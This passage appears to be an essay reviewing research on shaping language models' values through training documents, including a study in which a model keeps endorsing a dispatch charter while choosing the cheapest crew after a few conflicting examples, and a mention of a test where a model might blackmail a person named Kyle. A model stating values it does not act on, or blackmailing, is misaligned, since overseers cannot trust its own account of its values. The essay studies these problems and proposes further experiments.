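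Less reassuringly, Kutasov and colleagues also found that after this training, a model's answers differed depending on whether they asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think". The difference remained when later training included answers that fitted the constitution well, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it. They take this to mean that the model doesn't fully attach to the Claude character.

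A model could answer "what does Claude think" from knowledge alone, just as a historian can say what a Stoic would think about losing a fortune. Its answers to "what do you think" come closer to testing whether it has adopted Claude's values, but they are still statements rather than behavior. If the two sets of answers differ, developers can't use a fluent account of Claude's values to predict what the model will do in scenarios that contain no cues about Claude.

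Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated reciting values from acting on them much more sharply. They worked outside the large AI companies and used public models with up to 110 billion parameters. One of them, David Africa, had also worked on *Alignment Pretraining*. Midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Here, the model trains on documents about a set of values before it learns to act as an assistant.

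One experiment used an invented world in which an AI assigns trading runs to crews. A charter sets which crews qualify for each run and gives it to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, with further rules for ties. None of the rules involve price, but a dispatcher who cares only about profit would hire the cheapest crew. The largest model was trained first on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 example assignments. In every example, the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew, so either motive could explain the assignments.

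The researchers tested the model on assignments where the motives conflict, and it followed the charter 90% of the time. The examples had not shown which motive to follow, so the model had learned this from the documents. The researchers then repeated the training, except that in 164 of the examples (2%) the cheapest crew got the job although the charter favoured another. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

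Yet conversation alone would not have revealed the difference between the two models. Their answers about the charter's clauses were about equally accurate, and expressed a preference for rules over profit at roughly equal rates.

The same thing could happen in a hospital. Suppose developers train a model on documents about why nobody should die alone, and then on past staff rosters. On most nights, there were enough staff that even the cheapest roster left someone free to sit with each dying patient. On a few nights, a manager saved money by leaving a dying patient alone. The model might learn from those nights to put cost first, while still explaining movingly why nobody should die alone.

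It is less surprising than it sounds that 2% of the examples could outweigh so many documents. The other 98% said nothing about which motive should win, so all of the clear evidence in the examples favoured profit. Suppose a learner starts out a million times more confident in the charter than in profit, and each clear example is twice as likely if profit is the real motive. After n such examples, the odds in favour of the charter are

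1,000,000 / 2ⁿ

and after 20 examples they are about even. Language models don't update by this formula, but it shows how quickly consistent examples can overwhelm a strong expectation. A person who stood by the charter on reflection would presumably respond differently, by asking why those 164 crews got the job. The model's training gave it no reason to object to the examples.

The profit motive was harder to train away. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and 2% of examples favouring the charter reduced this to 46%. Ordinary text contains many people looking for the cheapest option, so pretraining may already have made that motive familiar.

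Baines and colleagues acknowledge that they ran most versions of the experiment only once, that the experiment's world is simple, and that companies may have better methods they haven't published. The result shows that a model can still endorse a value after the value has stopped guiding its choices, but it doesn't establish that Claude's training would fail in the same way.

### Rules that nobody demonstrated

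Developers can't show a model every situation in advance, so they hope that documents about a value will lead the model to apply it in new situations. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the charter's seven clauses out of the example assignments, while the documents described all seven. The largest model followed the two omitted clauses 19% of the time without the documents and 53% of the time with them. For a smaller model, the figures were 26% and 37%.

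The documents included many worked examples of dispatchers applying the clauses. When the researchers replaced the examples for the two missing clauses with general descriptions of good dispatchers, the gains shrank. So some of the apparent learning from principles was learning from examples.

Together with Anthropic's results, this suggests that a text influences a model's behavior most when it shows someone acting and explains why. Luard's diary shows the action but gives few reasons, while an essay arguing that the dead deserve visitors would give reasons but might not show anyone acting. A nurse could do both by describing a particular night, what she considered doing, and why she stayed. Applying the results to human accounts like these is an extrapolation, because the examples in the experiments showed AI systems doing tasks much like the ones on the test.

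### Whether later training wears it away

Developers usually keep training a model after teaching it values, and findings differ on what happens then. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and computer code, and the models made misaligned choices about as often as before. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and is trained to favour those that earn rewards.

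In a much smaller study, *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach compassion for animals to a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on nearly 3,000 synthetic documents, mostly in the style of institutional reports, about organisations that considered animals' welfare and got better results. The documents contained no instructions to care about animals. On a test of reasoning about animals, the model scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. This advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

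The comparison was unequal because the first model trained on about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the second on about 0.2 million. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, so it may have given higher grades to answers in a style like its own. Neither problem explains the loss of the advantage, so that result is still worth taking seriously.

The amount of text could explain much of the disagreement. Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many synthetic tokens as Brazilek and Tidmarsh did. The behavior rewarded in later training probably matters too. Anthropic's reinforcement learning was meant to make the model less harmful, so it encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents.

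Baines and colleagues tried reinforcement learning that rewarded correct assignments without favouring either motive. When the model answered without reasoning first, training on the charter made only an 8-point difference, and the model mostly hired the cheapest crew. When it reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. They also report that, in a test at OpenAI, Korbak and colleagues found that such effects tend to disappear once models are trained to reason.

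Anthropic developed the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained the models, and ran the tests on them. It has much better access to the models than anyone else, but also a commercial interest in showing that Claude is safe. Kutasov and colleagues are open about many of the limits. They can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss, and other developers might not get the same results. Baines and colleagues independently tested the general approach, but they used other documents and other models, so their results neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's figures.

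### From AI characters to human lives

These experiments show that training on stories and explanations can change what a model does, at least in tests. They are weaker evidence about memoirs because models wrote the texts and most of the characters are AI systems.

The difference in characters matters because of how the training seems to work. From a document in which an AI refuses to deceive its developers, a model can learn how AI systems behave, and it can apply this to itself when told that it is an AI. From Luard's diary, it can learn how a nurse behaved in 1915. But a model could become excellent at predicting nurses and have no reason to think that an assistant would behave like one. Gwern has a similar doubt about training on fiction.

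Human accounts could still help. Developers could follow each memoir with a document explaining that the assistant shares the writer's values, such as a nurse's concern for the dying. The model might also apply those values to the assistant without such a document, since its idea of an assistant already draws on what it knows about helpful people. Kutasov and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they expect a character with good mental health to have other good qualities. But their stories already give the human traits to an AI, while a model trained on memoirs alone would have to make that connection itself.

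A model wrote the inner monologues in the stories, and nobody knows whether it has ever felt anything like what they describe. If the monologues did improve the conduct of models trained on them, a text can have this effect without reporting a real experience. A made-up account of someone resisting temptation might work as well as a true one.

Real accounts are still necessary, since the model could write a convincing struggle with self-criticism only because so many people had described theirs. Human experience may therefore have influenced Claude's conduct indirectly, through the stories. But a model that writes from what it has read will tend to repeat common patterns, and it might never include the jam tins, or a patient who wants the nurse to leave.

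These results also have no bearing on what experience is like. The desperation pattern that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude can influence behaviour whether or not it involves feeling, and the same is true of whatever training on these stories changes in a model. A model that refuses to blackmail Kyle may have no idea what his fear would have been like, even by Cath's bronze standard.

### A test with real memoirs

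None of these four studies trained one model on human memoirs, diaries or testimony and another on the same amount of other text. Such a test looks affordable. If a memoir has 100,000 words and three words make four tokens, it comes to about 133,000 tokens, so it would take

30,000,000 / 133,000 ≈ 225 memoirs

to match Anthropic's 12,000 stories about mental health. Researchers could collect unpublished accounts from people who have cared for the dying, with their consent, so that the models wouldn't have trained on them already. They could then prepare several collections of equal size:

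- the accounts as people wrote them
- the same events retold in the third person, without the writers' thoughts and feelings
- invented first-person accounts by a model
- textbooks and guidelines on caring for the dying
- unrelated text

Every model would start from the same pretrained version and get the same fine-tuning afterwards. Comparing the original accounts with the retellings would show whether the writers' thoughts and feelings add anything to the bare events. Comparing them with the invented accounts would show whether it matters that the writer lived through the events. The textbooks would show whether stories have any advantage over explanations.

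The researchers would also need to test knowledge and conduct separately. To test knowledge, they could have each model predict the writers' judgements of new cases. To test conduct, they could have each model run a simulated ward for several weeks, where nobody mentions loneliness and a cheaper roster is always available. They could then add a few rosters that put cost first, as Baines and colleagues did, and see which models still sent someone to sit with dying patients.

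If the invented accounts changed a model's conduct as much as the real ones, developers would have little reason to train on private diaries for that purpose. They would still need to ask real people which conduct to aim for. For example, a model can generate stories about a nurse who stays until the end and another who knows when to leave the room, but those stories wouldn't show which nurse the patients would have wanted.
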